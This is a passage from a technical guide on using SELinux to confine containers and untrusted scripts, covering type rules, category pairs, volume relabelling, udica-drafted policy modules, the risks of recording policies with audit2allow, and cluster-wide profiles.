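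allowed(s, t, c) = ⋃ R(a, b, c), for every a in A(s) and b in A(t)

A process gets the union of the permissions in all matching allow rules, so it gets none if no rule matches. The security server then applies constraints, which can remove permissions based on users, roles or levels. Gentoo Wiki notes that SELinux can therefore deny a process access even when a suitable allow rule exists.

Boebert and Kain could check their policy by reading a table with six cells. ImperialViolet counted 2,727 types in the default policy of Fedora 11, a Linux distribution from 2009, which makes about 7.4 million possible pairs of types, too many to check by eye. An administrator can search the rules for a particular domain with a tool such as `sesearch`, but it is still easy to grant more than intended, because a single rule that uses an attribute can cover hundreds of types.

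### Moving to another domain

When a process executes a program, it normally stays in its current domain. For the stranger's script to run in `script_t`, something has to move it there. Suppose a small launcher program runs in the domain `launcher_t`, and the script file has the type `script_exec_t`. The move needs these rules:

```
allow launcher_t script_exec_t:file { execute getattr open read };
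allow launcher_t script_t:process transition;
allow script_t script_exec_t:file entrypoint;
type_transition launcher_t script_exec_t:process script_t;
```

The first rule lets the launcher execute the file. The second lets a process change from `launcher_t` to `script_t`, and the third lets a process enter `script_t` by executing this type of file. The last rule makes the change happen automatically whenever the launcher executes the file, but grants no permissions.

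Loscocco and Smalley explain that the policy needs the `entrypoint` permission because of the dynamic loader, a system program that loads shared libraries. Most programs rely on the loader, so most domains must be able to execute it. Without a separate check on entry, a process permitted to change domain could do so by executing the loader, which can run other programs. An attacker might use this to run hostile code in a domain meant for one trusted program.

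If the launcher runs `python3 script.py`, the file it executes is the Python interpreter, so the rule for `script_exec_t` doesn't apply and the script stays in `launcher_t`. For the rule to apply, the launcher has to execute `script.py` directly, and the script's first line has to name the interpreter.

### Levels and categories

A level consists of a sensitivity, such as `s0` or `s1`, and optionally a set of categories. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux Multi-Level Security* explains the notation, in which `s0:c1,c4.c8` means sensitivity 0 with category 1 and categories 4 to 8. A process can also have a range of levels, written with a hyphen, from its current level to the highest it is cleared for.

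SELinux compares levels by dominance. If one level has sensitivity s₁ and category set C₁, and another has s₂ and C₂, then:

(s₁, C₁) dominates (s₂, C₂) exactly when s₁ ≥ s₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

For example, `s1:c1,c2` dominates `s0:c1`. It does not dominate `s0:c3`, despite its higher sensitivity, because its categories don't include `c3`. Since `s0:c3` doesn't dominate `s1:c1,c2` either, the two levels are incomparable.

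The classic use is the Bell–LaPadula model, which Red Hat's *Multi-Level Security (MLS)* sums up as no read up and no write down. A process can read a file only if the process's level dominates the file's, and can write to it only if the file's level dominates the process's. Jordan's example of Doe and Drake illustrates the same rule.

Most Linux systems use only the sensitivity `s0`, so levels differ only in their categories. To read or write a file, a process then usually needs all the file's categories. Container systems give each container its own pair of categories, which can keep two processes of the same type out of each other's files. The type rules and the ordinary permissions must also allow the access, even when the process's level dominates the file's.

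### Enforcing mode, permissive mode and booleans

In enforcing mode, SELinux blocks what the policy doesn't allow. In permissive mode, it makes the same decisions and logs the denials, but doesn't enforce them. Permissive mode is useful for testing a policy because a program that would often stop at its first refusal can keep running, and the log shows what else it would need. But permissive mode gives no protection, so it is a poor way to find out what hostile code would do.

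`getenforce` prints the current mode, and `setenforce 0` switches to permissive mode until the next restart. An administrator can also make a single domain permissive while the rest of the system stays enforcing. `getenforce` still prints "Enforcing" in that case, so someone who checks only that command may wrongly think the domain is confined.

Administrators can also disable SELinux entirely. The system then stops labelling new files, and turning SELinux back on requires relabelling the file systems. Red Hat recommends switching temporarily to permissive mode for debugging instead.

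Booleans are named switches that turn groups of rules on or off without a new policy. For example, turning on `deny_ptrace` stops processes from tracing each other as a debugger does. Red Hat says this setting, together with enforcing mode, protects systems against CVE-2019-13272, a kernel flaw in tracing that could give an attacker root. A policy for the stranger's script could put its network rules behind a boolean that is normally off.

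Even when a process runs as root, SELinux checks whether its domain may change the mode, load a policy or set a boolean, so a script running as root in `script_t` can't switch off its own confinement. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the reference monitor. However, the mode is stored in kernel memory, so an attacker who can write there through a kernel bug can change it.

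### An allowed access and a denied one

Suppose the system is in enforcing mode, the script runs in `script_t` under the analyst's Linux account, and the policy has the rules above. `/srv/data` holds `sales.csv`, which has type `script_data_t`. The analyst has also left a database password there in `db.key`, and the administrator has given that file type `secret_t`. The analyst's account can read both files.

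When the script opens `sales.csv`, the ordinary permissions allow it and the hook calls SELinux. The AVC has no entry yet, so the security server calculates the allowed permissions, which include `getattr`, `open` and `read`. Both levels are `s0`, so no level constraint blocks the access. The file opens, and SELinux doesn't normally log the access.

The script then tries `db.key`. The ordinary permissions again allow it, but the policy has no rule from `script_t` to `secret_t`. The access vector is empty, the call fails, and the kernel logs a message like this one, which is a single line in the log:

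```
type=AVC msg=audit(1796202000.412:907): avc:  denied  { read }
for  pid=4121 comm="script.py" name="db.key" dev="sda2" ino=51344
scontext=system_u:system_r:script_t:s0
tcontext=system_u:object_r:secret_t:s0 tclass=file permissive=0
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type=AVC` | The record describes an SELinux decision |
| `audit(1796202000.412:907)` | The time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 09:00 UTC on 2 December 2026) and the event's serial number |
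| `denied { read }` | The permission that the policy doesn't grant |
| `pid`, `comm` | The process number and the command name |
| `name`, `dev`, `ino` | The file's name without its directory, the disk it is on, and its inode number |
| `scontext` | The source label, which belongs to the process |
| `tcontext` | The target label, which belongs to the file |
| `tclass` | The object class |
| `permissive=0` | SELinux enforced the denial |

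Gentoo Wiki's *Where to find SELinux permission denial details* explains most of these fields. The two types, the class and the permission make up the missing rule, which would be `allow script_t secret_t:file read`. The command name is less reliable because a process can change it.

SELinux logs "denied" even in permissive mode, where it doesn't block the access, so the word doesn't prove that the access failed. An administrator can check the message for `permissive=0` and look at the system-call record that often accompanies it. According to Red Hat's *Raw Audit Messages*, `success=no` in that record means that the call failed, while `success=yes` means that it went through despite the logged denial.

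A denial like this one also doesn't show whether the script is hostile, since the script may simply read every file in its input directory. Adding the missing rule would remove the error but also let the script read the password. Moving `db.key` to another directory would be better.

### The targeted policy and unconfined programs

Red Hat's systems come with a policy called `targeted`, which confines selected programs, mainly services such as web and database servers. For example, a web server runs in `httpd_t`, and no rule lets it read the database's files. Writing tight rules for every program would be far more work and would break many of them, so the policy leaves most other software unconfined.

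An unconfined process still has a label, and the kernel still makes the SELinux checks, but the policy allows its domain nearly everything. A user's login shell normally runs in `unconfined_t`. Executing a program doesn't change the domain by default, so a script the analyst starts from that shell runs in `unconfined_t` too. It can read the analyst's private keys and send them over the network almost as if SELinux were absent, even though `getenforce` prints "Enforcing". To see whether SELinux confines a program, the analyst has to check its domain with `ps -Z`.

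Mapping the analyst's account to a confined user such as `user_u` would help a little, because the script could no longer use `sudo` to become root. But the script would still share a domain with the analyst's other programs and could read most of what they can read. Red Hat offers a choice between running a custom service in `unconfined_service_t` and writing a policy for it. Using `unconfined_service_t` is much easier but gives up most of the protection. To protect the analyst's keys, the script needs its own domain, which Docker can assign automatically when its SELinux support is on.

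## How does SELinux confine containers?

SELinux confines ordinary containers with one ready-made set of rules, so administrators don't have to write a policy for every program. All processes in containers share a type that gives them access to container files and little else on the host. Each container also gets two category numbers, which keep it out of other containers' files.

The rules come in a package called container-selinux. Dan Walsh, an engineer at Red Hat, recounts on the company's blog that he wrote the first version before Docker existed and adapted it later. A policy for an ordinary service has to list the files, ports and other programs the service uses. A container brings most of its files with it, so Walsh could let the program use those freely and restrict only its access to things outside the container. The same rules therefore work for a database, a mail server and the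 stranger's script (Red Hat, 2025).

### Types for the runtime, the processes and the files

The programs that set up containers, including the Docker daemon, containerd and runc, run in the domain `container_runtime_t`. They have to mount file systems, create devices and change labels, and openSUSE's published policy source (version 2.230.0) makes the domain unconfined. If a hostile image exploits a bug in the daemon during unpacking, SELinux does almost nothing to limit the damage.

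Container processes have the type `container_t`, and the files they may change have the type `container_file_t`. According to CRIU's *Security Enhanced Linux*, older policies use the names `svirt_lxc_net_t` and `svirt_sandbox_file_t` for these types, after the tool Walsh first wrote the rules for.

When SELinux support is on, Docker reads the default labels from a file that comes with the policy, adds a pair of categories and passes the result to runc. Just before runc replaces itself with the Python interpreter, it sets the label under which the kernel will run the next program. The policy allows this change of domain from `container_runtime_t` to `container_t`. Another rule allows the change when the analyst has set `no-new-privileges`, which would otherwise block it.

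### What `container_t` may do

This table combines openSUSE's policy source, the newer manual page *container_selinux* (version 2.247.0), and Walsh's descriptions. Ordinary permissions and Docker's other restrictions still apply.

| Object | Default access for `container_t` |
|---|---|
| Container files (`container_file_t`) | Read, write, create, delete and execute, if the categories fit |
| Read-only container content (`container_ro_file_t`) | Read and execute |
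| Programs and libraries under `/usr` | Read and execute |
| Home directories, `/etc/shadow`, databases under `/var` | No reading or writing |
| Network | Listen on any port and connect to any port |
| The host's network configuration, list of installed packages and kernel modules | Read |
| Kernel settings | Read all, change some network settings |
| Capabilities | Use any that the container has, except SYS_MODULE, MAC_ADMIN and MAC_OVERRIDE |

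The network row means that SELinux doesn't stop the script from sending the contents of `/srv/data` to a server, so the analyst still needs `--network none`. The policy lets `container_t` connect to every port, and no boolean controls that rule. The boolean `container_connect_any`, which is off by default, applies only to the runtime's domains in the source, although its description is "Determine whether container can connect to all TCP ports".

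SELinux adds little to Docker's limits on capabilities, because a boolean that is on by default permits nearly all capabilities. The policy also lets a container create user namespaces, though Docker's seccomp filter blocks this. The main benefit of container-selinux is protecting the host's files.

SELinux protects host files better against changes than against reading. Walsh's original tool ran many containers from the host's own copy of `/usr`, and people later mounted `/usr` into Docker containers, so he kept it readable to containers. Red Hat's 2025 article omits this exception when it says that an escaped process has no access to host files other than container content.

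Access to `/etc` is less certain. An escaped process could once read the host's `/etc/passwd`, which lists the user accounts. After some users objected, Walsh announced in a post for Project Atomic (2017) that he would remove containers' access to files in `/etc` with default labels, and CentOS's changelog records a change to that effect on 17 January 2017. But a later post, Walsh's *Container Labeling*, again describes files of the generic type `etc_t` as readable. The answer probably depends on the version of the policy, and an administrator can look it up:

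```
sesearch -A -s container_t -t etc_t -c file -p read
```

If the command prints a rule, containers have that access.

The manual page also shows that Docker's usual directory for unpacked images, `/var/lib/docker/overlay2`, has the type `container_ro_file_t` by default, so a script that escaped could read other images and any passwords built into them. The equivalent directory in containerd's own store has the writable type `container_file_t`, so only categories could protect the files there. Processes with the type `container_t` can also write to FUSE file systems, in which an ordinary program supplies the files, such as those that desktop systems use to show remote folders.

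### Category pairs

Types can't keep two containers apart, because both run in `container_t` and both have files of type `container_file_t`. The level part of the label separates them. The policy has 1,024 categories, numbered `c0` to `c1023`, and the runtime picks two different ones at random for each container. Their order doesn't matter, so the number of possible pairs is:

1024 × 1023 / 2 = 523,776

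To read or write a file, a process needs every category that the file has. If the stranger's script runs at `s0:c1,c2`, the results are:

| Level of the file | Access from `s0:c1,c2` | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `s0:c1,c2` | Allowed | The categories are the same |
| `s0:c1` | Allowed | The process has `c1` |
| `s0` | Allowed | The file has no categories |
| `s0:c1,c3` | Denied | The process lacks `c3` |
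| `s0:c3,c4` | Denied | The process lacks both |

Suppose the script has escaped and tries to write to another container's file with the level `s0:c3,c4`. The type rule permits it, since `container_t` may write to `container_file_t`. SELinux then applies the constraint on levels. The script's category set {c1, c2} doesn't contain {c3, c4}, so SELinux removes the write permission and the call fails.

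Because every container has exactly two categories, one container's set can contain another's only if the sets are equal. Containers with different pairs can therefore never use each other's private files. If some containers had three categories, one at `s0:c1,c2,c3` could use everything that belonged to the container at `s0:c1,c2`.

The pair must also be unique. According to Walsh's *Understanding SELinux labels for container runtimes*, the runtime records each container's label, so a restarted container keeps its pair and new containers don't receive one already in use. Podman, a container engine that Red Hat develops, shares this record with some related tools but not with Docker. If both engines choose pairs at random, a machine running 100 Docker containers and 100 Podman containers has about a 2% chance that a Docker container and a Podman container share a pair. Walsh advises against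 running the two engines side by side.

A similar problem can arise when an administrator removes a container but keeps its data, because a new container may later receive the same pair and gain access to that data. Walsh recommends running `restorecon -rF` on the directory to restore its default label.

Categories don't limit network traffic. Project Atomic (2016) notes that the default policy allows all network connections between containers, and that Docker's `--icc=false` option blocks them with firewall rules instead.

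### Why mounted directories fail, and what `:z` and `:Z` do

A bind mount keeps each file's SELinux label, so a directory that worked in a container elsewhere often produces "Permission denied" on a host with SELinux, even when the ordinary file permissions are correct.

*Using docker volumes on SELinux-enabled servers* (2017) describes an attempt to create a file from inside a container in the mounted host directory `/haproxy`. SELinux denied the write. The log showed that the process had the type `container_t` and the level `s0:c324,c837`, while the directory had the type `default_t`. Files have this type when the policy assigns them nothing more specific, and containers are not allowed to write to them.

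Docker and Podman can change the labels when they start the container. Both leave them alone unless the user adds one of two suffixes to the mount:

- `:z` gives the directory and everything in it the type `container_file_t` and the level `s0`, so all containers can use it.
- `:Z` gives the same type but adds the container's own pair of categories, so other containers can't use it.

With either the `:z` or `:Z` suffix, SELinux lets the container read and write the directory. Relabeling a large directory takes a while because the engine has to change the label on every file.

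The `:z` and `:Z` volume options are easy to confuse. Project Atomic's *Using volumes with Docker can cause problems with SELinux* (2015) describes a bug report in which a user labelled a volume for one container with `:Z` and then mounted it in another. The second container ran at `s0:c147,c266`, but the files were labelled `s0:c372,c410`, so SELinux blocked access. Mounting the volume again with `:Z` would give the second container access but shut out the first, even if it were still running. To share the volume, both containers need to mount it with `:z`.

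Two containers can also share a volume if both start at the same level, with `--security-opt label=level:s0:c100,c200`. This keeps all other containers out of the volume. But if either container escapes, it can attack the other's processes, since SELinux no longer separates them.

### Damage from relabelling

The suffixes relabel the host's own files, and the new labels remain after the container ends. If someone mounts the host's `/etc/passwd` into a container with `:Z`, other confined services on the machine may not be allowed to read the file under its new label, `container_file_t`. Those services can then no longer look up users and may stop working. Red Hat warns against relabelling `/home`, `/etc` and `/var/log` for this reason.

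Relabelling a home directory also weakens the protection of the files in it. Before the change, SELinux would stop an escaped container from reading the analyst's private keys. With `:z`, the keys are labelled as container files, which SELinux lets every container read. With `:Z`, SELinux lets only the container running the stranger's script read them.

If someone has already relabelled a directory, running `restorecon -RF` on it restores the default labels. For a container that must read system directories, a custom type is safer than relabelling them.

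### The analyst's two mounts

The script has to read `/srv/data` and write to `/srv/out`, so the two directories need different labels.

For `/srv/data`, `:Z` would grant too much. Docker's `readonly` option stops the script from writing through the mount, but not if the script escapes and finds the directory by its host path. The type `container_ro_file_t` fits better, because `container_t` can read it but not write to it. The analyst can set it once:

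```
sudo semanage fcontext -a -t container_ro_file_t '/srv/data(/.*)?'
sudo restorecon -RF /srv/data
```

The first command records the type for this path, and the second applies it. Files that the analyst later copies into the directory normally take the same type. A file moved there with `mv` usually keeps its old label, so the script can't read it until the analyst runs `restorecon` again. Files labeled this way have no categories, so other containers could read them after an escape.

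`/srv/out` belongs to one container at a time, so `:Z` is suitable. Docker accepts the suffix with `-v` but not with `--mount`, so the analyst has to replace the second `--mount` line of the hardened command with this:

```
-v /srv/out:/srv/out:Z
```

The analyst should check the path given to `-v` for typos before running the command. The hardened command uses `--rm`, so each run creates a new container with a new category pair, and Docker relabels the old charts every time. The analyst can still open them from an ordinary login shell, which is unconfined. If a confined web server publishes the charts, the new labels may block it, so the analyst should copy the charts elsewhere before publishing them.

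### Turning the protection on and checking it

Podman uses SELinux by default on a host where it is enabled, but Docker doesn't. Walsh, who wrote the policy and so isn't a neutral judge, calls Docker's choice "a big mistake" in the 2025 article. Unless its SELinux support is turned on, Docker doesn't assign labels, and its containers run in `container_runtime_t` or `spc_t`, depending on the policy version. Both domains are unconfined, and `getenforce` doesn't show this.

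To turn the protection on, the administrator starts the Docker daemon with `--selinux-enabled` or adds this to `/etc/docker/daemon.json`, then restarts the daemon:

```
{ "selinux-enabled": true }
```

Containers created before the change probably stay unconfined, according to Project Atomic, so deleting and recreating them is safest. Their volumes may also need new labels, because Docker ignores `:z` and `:Z` while its SELinux support is off.

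Three commands show whether it worked:

```
getenforce
docker info | grep -i selinux
docker run --rm analysis cat /proc/self/attr/current
```

The first should print "Enforcing", and the second should print a line with `selinux` from Docker's list of security options. The third prints the label of a process in a new container. The label should contain `container_t` and two categories, as in `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c147,c266`. `ps -eZ | grep container_t` lists the confined processes in containers that are already running.

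`semanage permissive -l` shows whether `container_t` is one of the domains that an administrator has made permissive.

### Options that turn it off

Forum answers to "Permission denied" errors often suggest `--security-opt label=disable`. This starts the container in `spc_t`, short for "super privileged container", and SELinux no longer protects the host from it. Despite the name, the container gains no capabilities and keeps its namespaces and seccomp filter.

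The `--privileged` flag has the same effect on the label. Red Hat says that `--pid=host` and `--ipc=host`, which let a container see the host's processes or use its shared memory, also disable the separation. People use `--pid=host` for monitoring and debugging tools and may not expect it to affect file access.

If a process in `spc_t` escapes its container, only ordinary permissions and its remaining capabilities limit it. If the container was rootless, the process can read and change the SSH keys of the user who started the container. If a root daemon ran the container, the process may be able to reach every file on the host.

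### AppArmor on Ubuntu and Debian

Ubuntu and Debian normally use AppArmor, another Linux Security Module. It gives each program a profile, a list of rules that mostly refer to files by path, so the files don't need labels.

On hosts that support AppArmor, Docker automatically generates a profile named `docker-default`, loads it into the kernel and applies it to every container. Bind mounts work without relabeling. As with SELinux, the daemon itself normally remains unconfined.

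Docker describes the profile as "moderately protective". The version printed in an older revision of Moby's documentation first allows network access, capabilities, file access and unmounting in general, then forbids particular actions, mainly mounting file systems and writing to sensitive files under `/proc` and `/sys`. The SELinux policy for containers instead lists what is permitted, as Saltzer and Schroeder advise.

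Docker can't easily make its default AppArmor profile stricter, because the same path can refer to different files on the host and in a container. A program in a container may need to write to `/etc` or `/home` in its own image, so a rule that blocked those paths to protect the host would break the program. SELinux can tell the files apart because the host's `/etc/shadow` and the image's `/etc/shadow` have different labels. An AppArmor profile for one known program can be much stricter, since its author knows which paths the program uses.

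All containers also share the `docker-default` profile, which has no equivalent of category pairs. If a process in one container reaches another container's files, the profile treats them the same as the process's own files.

### What an escaped process can still reach

Suppose the script runs as root with Docker's default capabilities, and a runtime bug gives it access to the host's root directory. The script has bypassed the mount namespace, but it still runs under the `container_t` type on an SELinux host or the `docker-default` profile on an AppArmor host.

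The script first tries to read a private key in `/home/analyst/.ssh`. The ordinary permissions give only the analyst access to the file, but root can ignore them because it has DAC_OVERRIDE, one of the default capabilities. On the SELinux host, the call fails because the policy has no rule that lets `container_t` read SSH keys. On the AppArmor host, the script can read the key because the general permission for files covers it.

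The script then tries to create a file in `/etc/cron.d`, a directory of scheduled commands. SELinux denies the write, whereas AppArmor allows it, and within a minute the host's scheduler can run the script's command as root outside the container.

| Target on the host | SELinux (`container_t`) | AppArmor (`docker-default`) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's private keys | Denied | Read and write |
| New job in `/etc/cron.d` | Denied | Create |
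| Programs under `/usr` | Read and execute | Read, write and execute |
| `/srv/data` as `container_ro_file_t` | Read | Read and write |
| `/srv/out` after `:Z` | Read and write | Read and write |
| Another container's `:Z` volume | Denied | Read and write |
| Another container's `:z` volume | Read and write | Read and write |

In the last two rows, the SELinux suffixes only identify the volumes, since relabelling has no effect under AppArmor. The table is for hosts whose file systems are writable.

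The analyst's hardened command would change the AppArmor column considerably. It runs the script as user 1500 without capabilities, so ordinary file permissions alone would stop an escaped script from accessing the keys or writing to `/etc/cron.d`. SELinux matters most when that protection fails, for example because the image has to run as root or the escape gives the script root privileges.

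## How do you write a policy for one piece of external code?

An administrator can give one container its own SELinux type, with rules specific to the code inside it. In practice, a tool generates draft rules, and the administrator deletes those the code doesn't need and tests the rest.

The default type, `container_t`, has to suit every container, so it fits none of them closely. Fedora Magazine's *Use udica to build SELinux policy for containers* describes it as too strict for Fluentd, a log collector that has to read the host's `/var/log`, and too loose for a program that needs one port or none.

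When `container_t` blocks something a container needs, people often turn SELinux off for that container. Another quick fix is to add the missing rule to `container_t`, but Red Hat warns that this gives every other container on the machine the same access. For the analyst's script, `container_t` is too permissive because it allows network access and capabilities, and the script needs neither.

### Drafting a module with udica

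A policy module is a file of rules that an administrator can add to or remove from the loaded policy without editing anything else. The tool Udica drafts a module from a container's description, which lists its mounted directories, published ports and capabilities. Udica looks up the SELinux type of each directory and port, then writes rules for those types. For common needs, such as reading home directories, it adds ready-made templates.

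The project's README, *udica*, says that the container has to be running before the tool can generate a policy. The analyst doesn't want to run the script before its policy exists, but udica reads only the container's settings, so the container can run `sleep` instead of the script.

Suppose the stranger's instructions publish port 8080, so that users can watch the script's progress in a browser. The analyst copies that setting into the draft to see what access it would bring:

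```
sudo semanage fcontext -a -t container_file_t '/srv/out(/.*)?'
docker run -d --rm --name draft --user 1500:1500 -p 8080:8080 \
  -v /srv/data:/srv/data:ro -v /srv/out:/srv/out:rw \
  analysis sleep 600
docker inspect draft > draft.json
sudo udica -j draft.json -c KILL analysis_script
```

The first command records a type for `/srv/out` in the policy. Docker's `:Z` suffix relabels the files but doesn't change that record, so without the command udica might write rules for the general type that covers most of `/srv`. The analyst already gave `/srv/data` the type `container_ro_file_t`.

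The `-c` option lists capabilities. According to openSUSE's *udica* manual page, the tool can't detect them for Docker containers, so the analyst has to supply them. The manual describes no way to give an empty list, so the analyst names a fairly harmless capability and deletes the resulting line from the policy.

### Reading the draft

Udica writes the module in SELinux's Common Intermediate Language (CIL). With the file permissions shortened, `analysis_script.cil` looks roughly like this:

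```
(block analysis_script
  (blockinherit container)
  (blockinherit restricted_net_container)
  (allow process process (capability (kill)))
  (allow process http_cache_port_t (tcp_socket (name_bind)))
  (allow process container_ro_file_t (dir (getattr open read search)))
  (allow process container_ro_file_t (file (getattr open read)))
  (allow process container_file_t (dir (add_name open read search write)))
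  (allow process container_file_t (file (create getattr open read write)))
)
```

A `block` creates a namespace, as Debian's *Container Statements* explains, so the type `process` inside the block `analysis_script` has the full name `analysis_script.process`. `blockinherit` copies a template's contents into the block. The `container` template creates the `process` type and gives it the basic access that every container needs, including using container files. The allow rules have the same parts as ordinary SELinux rules, in the same order.

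The second template, `restricted_net_container`, has a misleading name. According to its source in AlmaLinux's *import udica-0.2.6-1*, it lets the process create TCP and UDP sockets and connect to any port of type `http_port_t`, which includes the usual web ports 80 and 443. A script with this access could send all of `/srv/data` to a web server. The analyst deletes the template's line, the port rule below it and the capability rule.

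Other drafts can allow more than the user asked for, because Udica's rules refer to types and one type often covers several things. In the README's example, port 21 shares its type with ports 989 and 990. If someone mounts a single folder from a home directory, the draft may allow access to almost everything in that home directory, because nearly all of it has the type `user_home_t`. The template for home directories also grants DAC_OVERRIDE, the capability to ignore ordinary file permissions. A folder with its own type avoids the problem, as the analyst's two directories do.

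The finished module inherits access to container files from the template, so it is no stricter than `container_t` about files. It does give the analyst control over network access and capabilities.

### Loading and testing it

Udica prints the command for loading the draft, including the templates. The edited module needs only the basic one:

```
sudo semodule -i analysis_script.cil \
  /usr/share/udica/templates/base_container.cil
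```

The analyst then adds one line to the hardened `docker run` command, which otherwise stays the same:

```
--security-opt label=type:analysis_script.process \
```

Docker still adds a pair of categories, which keeps the script separate from other containers. Running `cat /proc/self/attr/current` instead of the script should print a label with the new type.

Next come two short tests, which also take the place of the script at the end of the command:

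```
python3 -c 'open("/srv/out/test.txt", "w").write("ok")'
python3 -c 'import socket; socket.create_server(("", 8080))'
```

The first should finish without a message and leave a file in `/srv/out`. The second tries to listen on port 8080 and should stop with `PermissionError`. Docker's `--network none` doesn't prevent a program from listening inside its own container, so the refusal comes from SELinux, and the audit log should normally contain a matching denial. Red Hat's *Creating SELinux policies for containers* tests its example the same way, with a container that can write to `/var/spool` and listen on port 21 but not on port 80.

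If the permitted action succeeds and the forbidden one fails, the policy is probably in force. If both fail, the module may be too strict or a label may be wrong. If both succeed, the container is probably running under another type or in permissive mode.

Each test covers one action, so it's worth searching the rules as well:

```
sesearch -A -s analysis_script.process -c tcp_socket -p create
sesearch -A -s analysis_script.process -c udp_socket -p create
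```

If these commands print nothing, the script can't create an ordinary internet socket. The restriction still applies if someone forgets `--network none`, or if the script escapes into the host's network but keeps its SELinux label.

### Deny rules

Deleting an allow rule from a module doesn't guarantee that the access is gone, because a rule in any other loaded module can also grant it. That rule may match the script's type through an attribute. If a colleague later loads a module that lets all containers use the network, the script will gain network access too, even though nobody edited `analysis_script.cil`.

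A deny rule prevents this. The analyst can add two lines inside the block:

```
(deny process self (tcp_socket (create)))
(deny process self (udp_socket (create)))
```

When the tools build the policy, they collect the permissions that the allow rules grant, then remove any that the deny rules name. The result doesn't depend on which module each rule came from or the order in which the administrator loaded the modules. The word `self` means objects with the process's own type, which includes its sockets. A complete version would also list the less common kinds of socket.

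SELinux's user-space tools have supported deny rules since version 3.6, released in 2023. Older tools can't load a module that contains them. Feistel Party's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* (2026) demonstrates an emergency deny rule against the kernel flaw Copy Fail. A command run in a container could use the kernel's cryptographic sockets before the deny module was loaded, and the same command failed afterwards.

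Deny rules work well as a backstop, but a policy made mainly of them would have the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. Deny rules can also confuse the next administrator, who may add a correct allow rule and find that the program still fails.

### Why recording a program's behaviour is risky

Udica's draft policy may lack a permission the code needs. Administrators usually fix this with `audit2allow`, which reads denials from the audit log and prints the allow rules that would have prevented them. They switch to permissive mode, run the program, and turn every logged denial into policy.

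Nikhil Mungale's tutorial for Red Hat Developer, *How custom SELinux policies secure servers and containers* (2023), goes through this loop. It switches the whole machine to permissive mode, runs a test script on a directory, and appends all the output of `audit2allow` to the policy file. The script's last command, apparently by mistake, gives the directory `unconfined_t`, a type meant for processes. `audit2allow` produces a rule that permits this, and the rule ends up in the finished policy.

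With hostile code, the same loop can approve an attack. Suppose the analyst records the stranger's script in permissive mode, and the script reads `db.key`, the forgotten database password in `/srv/data`, which has the type `secret_t`. The read succeeds, and `audit2allow` turns the logged denial into something like this:

```
allow analysis_script.process secret_t:file { open read };
```

The script has already stolen the password once, and if the analyst adds the rule, it will have permission to do so again. The rule looks much like the ones the script legitimately needs. The script could also behave well during the recording and attack later. The policy would then block new kinds of access, but not misuse of the access the script already had.

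An administrator can read the rules before loading them. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 46 people, mostly IT students and members of a Linux user group and a security association, and analysed the results of the 39 who finished. Each participant used three systems in random order: SELinux, AppArmor, and the researchers' own FBAC-LSM. With each, they had to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that was secretly a simulated Trojan horse.

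AppArmor's tool recorded what the game did and asked the user to allow or refuse each access. Of the participants who ended up with an enforced AppArmor policy, 74% had let the game read the file of hashed passwords, and 68% had given it unrestricted network access. The researchers had loosened the ordinary permissions on purpose, so nothing else protected the password file. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, and some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious.

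So few participants finished an SELinux policy for the game that no comparison was possible. Schreuders and colleagues believed most people left the rules from `audit2allow` unedited. They expected SELinux to do worse than AppArmor here because SELinux had no tool for reviewing rules one by one.

The analyst can avoid most of this by deciding in advance what the script should need. The analyst can also run the script in enforcing mode on made-up data, on a machine with no secrets. This is slower because the script may stop at each denial, but it lets the analyst consider one access at a time. `audit2allow -M` doesn't work for modules that udica wrote, but udica's `--append-rules` option does. It also turns denials into rules automatically, so the analyst should review its output in the same way.

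### Policies on a cluster

Loading a module by hand is manageable on one machine. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines and may start the same container on any of them, but the container can't start with its custom type on a machine that lacks the module. The Security Profiles Operator solves this by storing the policies as objects in the cluster and installing them on every machine, or node.

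The documentation of OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform OpenShift, has an example for the web server nginx. Its central part, slightly shortened, is:

```
kind: SelinuxProfile
metadata:
  name: nginx-secure
spec:
  inherit:
  - kind: System
    name: container
  allow:
    '@self':
      tcp_socket: [listen]
    http_cache_port_t:
      tcp_socket: [name_bind]
```

The operator translates this into a CIL block like udica's, with the type `nginx-secure.process`. The administrator names that type in the description of a pod, a group of containers that run together. A ProfileBinding object can attach the profile to every new pod that uses a particular image, so developers don't have to remember to add it. A binding affects existing pods only after they are recreated.

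Using a custom SELinux type in Kubernetes weakens another check. Kubernetes can refuse pods with dangerous settings, but its only standard that accepts a custom type is "privileged", which accepts nearly everything. To give one pod a stricter type, the administrator has to label its whole namespace (a named section of the cluster) as privileged, and the check then no longer stops someone from starting a privileged container there. OpenShift has a separate set of checks, security context constraints, that can limit who may do so. It makes sense to give external code its own namespace.

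The operator can also record a profile by running the chosen pod under a permissive type, collecting the denials, and writing the profile when the pod ends. OKD presents this as a way to create baseline profiles, which is reasonable for a company's own web server. For external code, recording has the same weakness as `audit2allow`, and the operator then installs the resulting profile throughout the cluster.

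Red Hat's *Security Profiles Operator* describes version 0.10.0 of the operator, from 2026, which supports only nodes that run the same release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux CoreOS. The operator also becomes another program to trust because it installs profiles through a privileged process on each node, according to instructions from Chainguard, a company that sells hardened images.

### Blastwall's strict class and named exception

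Clusters often end up with exceptions that nobody remembers approving. For example, when strict settings prevent someone from building container images inside a container, a colleague may make that container privileged. Greg Procunier, a solution architect at Red Hat, built Blastwall (2026) to try out a more orderly way to handle such exceptions. He calls it a proof of concept and says it is neither a Red Hat product nor a mitigation for any vulnerability.

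Blastwall uses the Security Profiles Operator to install two policies. Ordinary pods get the class `blastwall`, which stops them from creating user namespaces and from reaching several other risky parts of the kernel. Build jobs that need nested containers get `blastwall-nested`, which allows user namespaces but keeps the other prohibitions. It grants no extra capabilities, host directories or privileged mode. It also has its own service account, the identity under which the pod runs, so an administrator can see who is using the exception.

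Small programs called probes then run inside selected pods to check that each pod has the expected SELinux type and that the policy behaves as intended, without carrying out a real attack. This automates the analyst's two tests and can catch a profile that exists but isn't in force. The probes can't show that the policy would stop an attack that exploits an unknown kernel flaw, and Procunier presents the design as a supplement to patching.

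### Are the policies too complex to get right?

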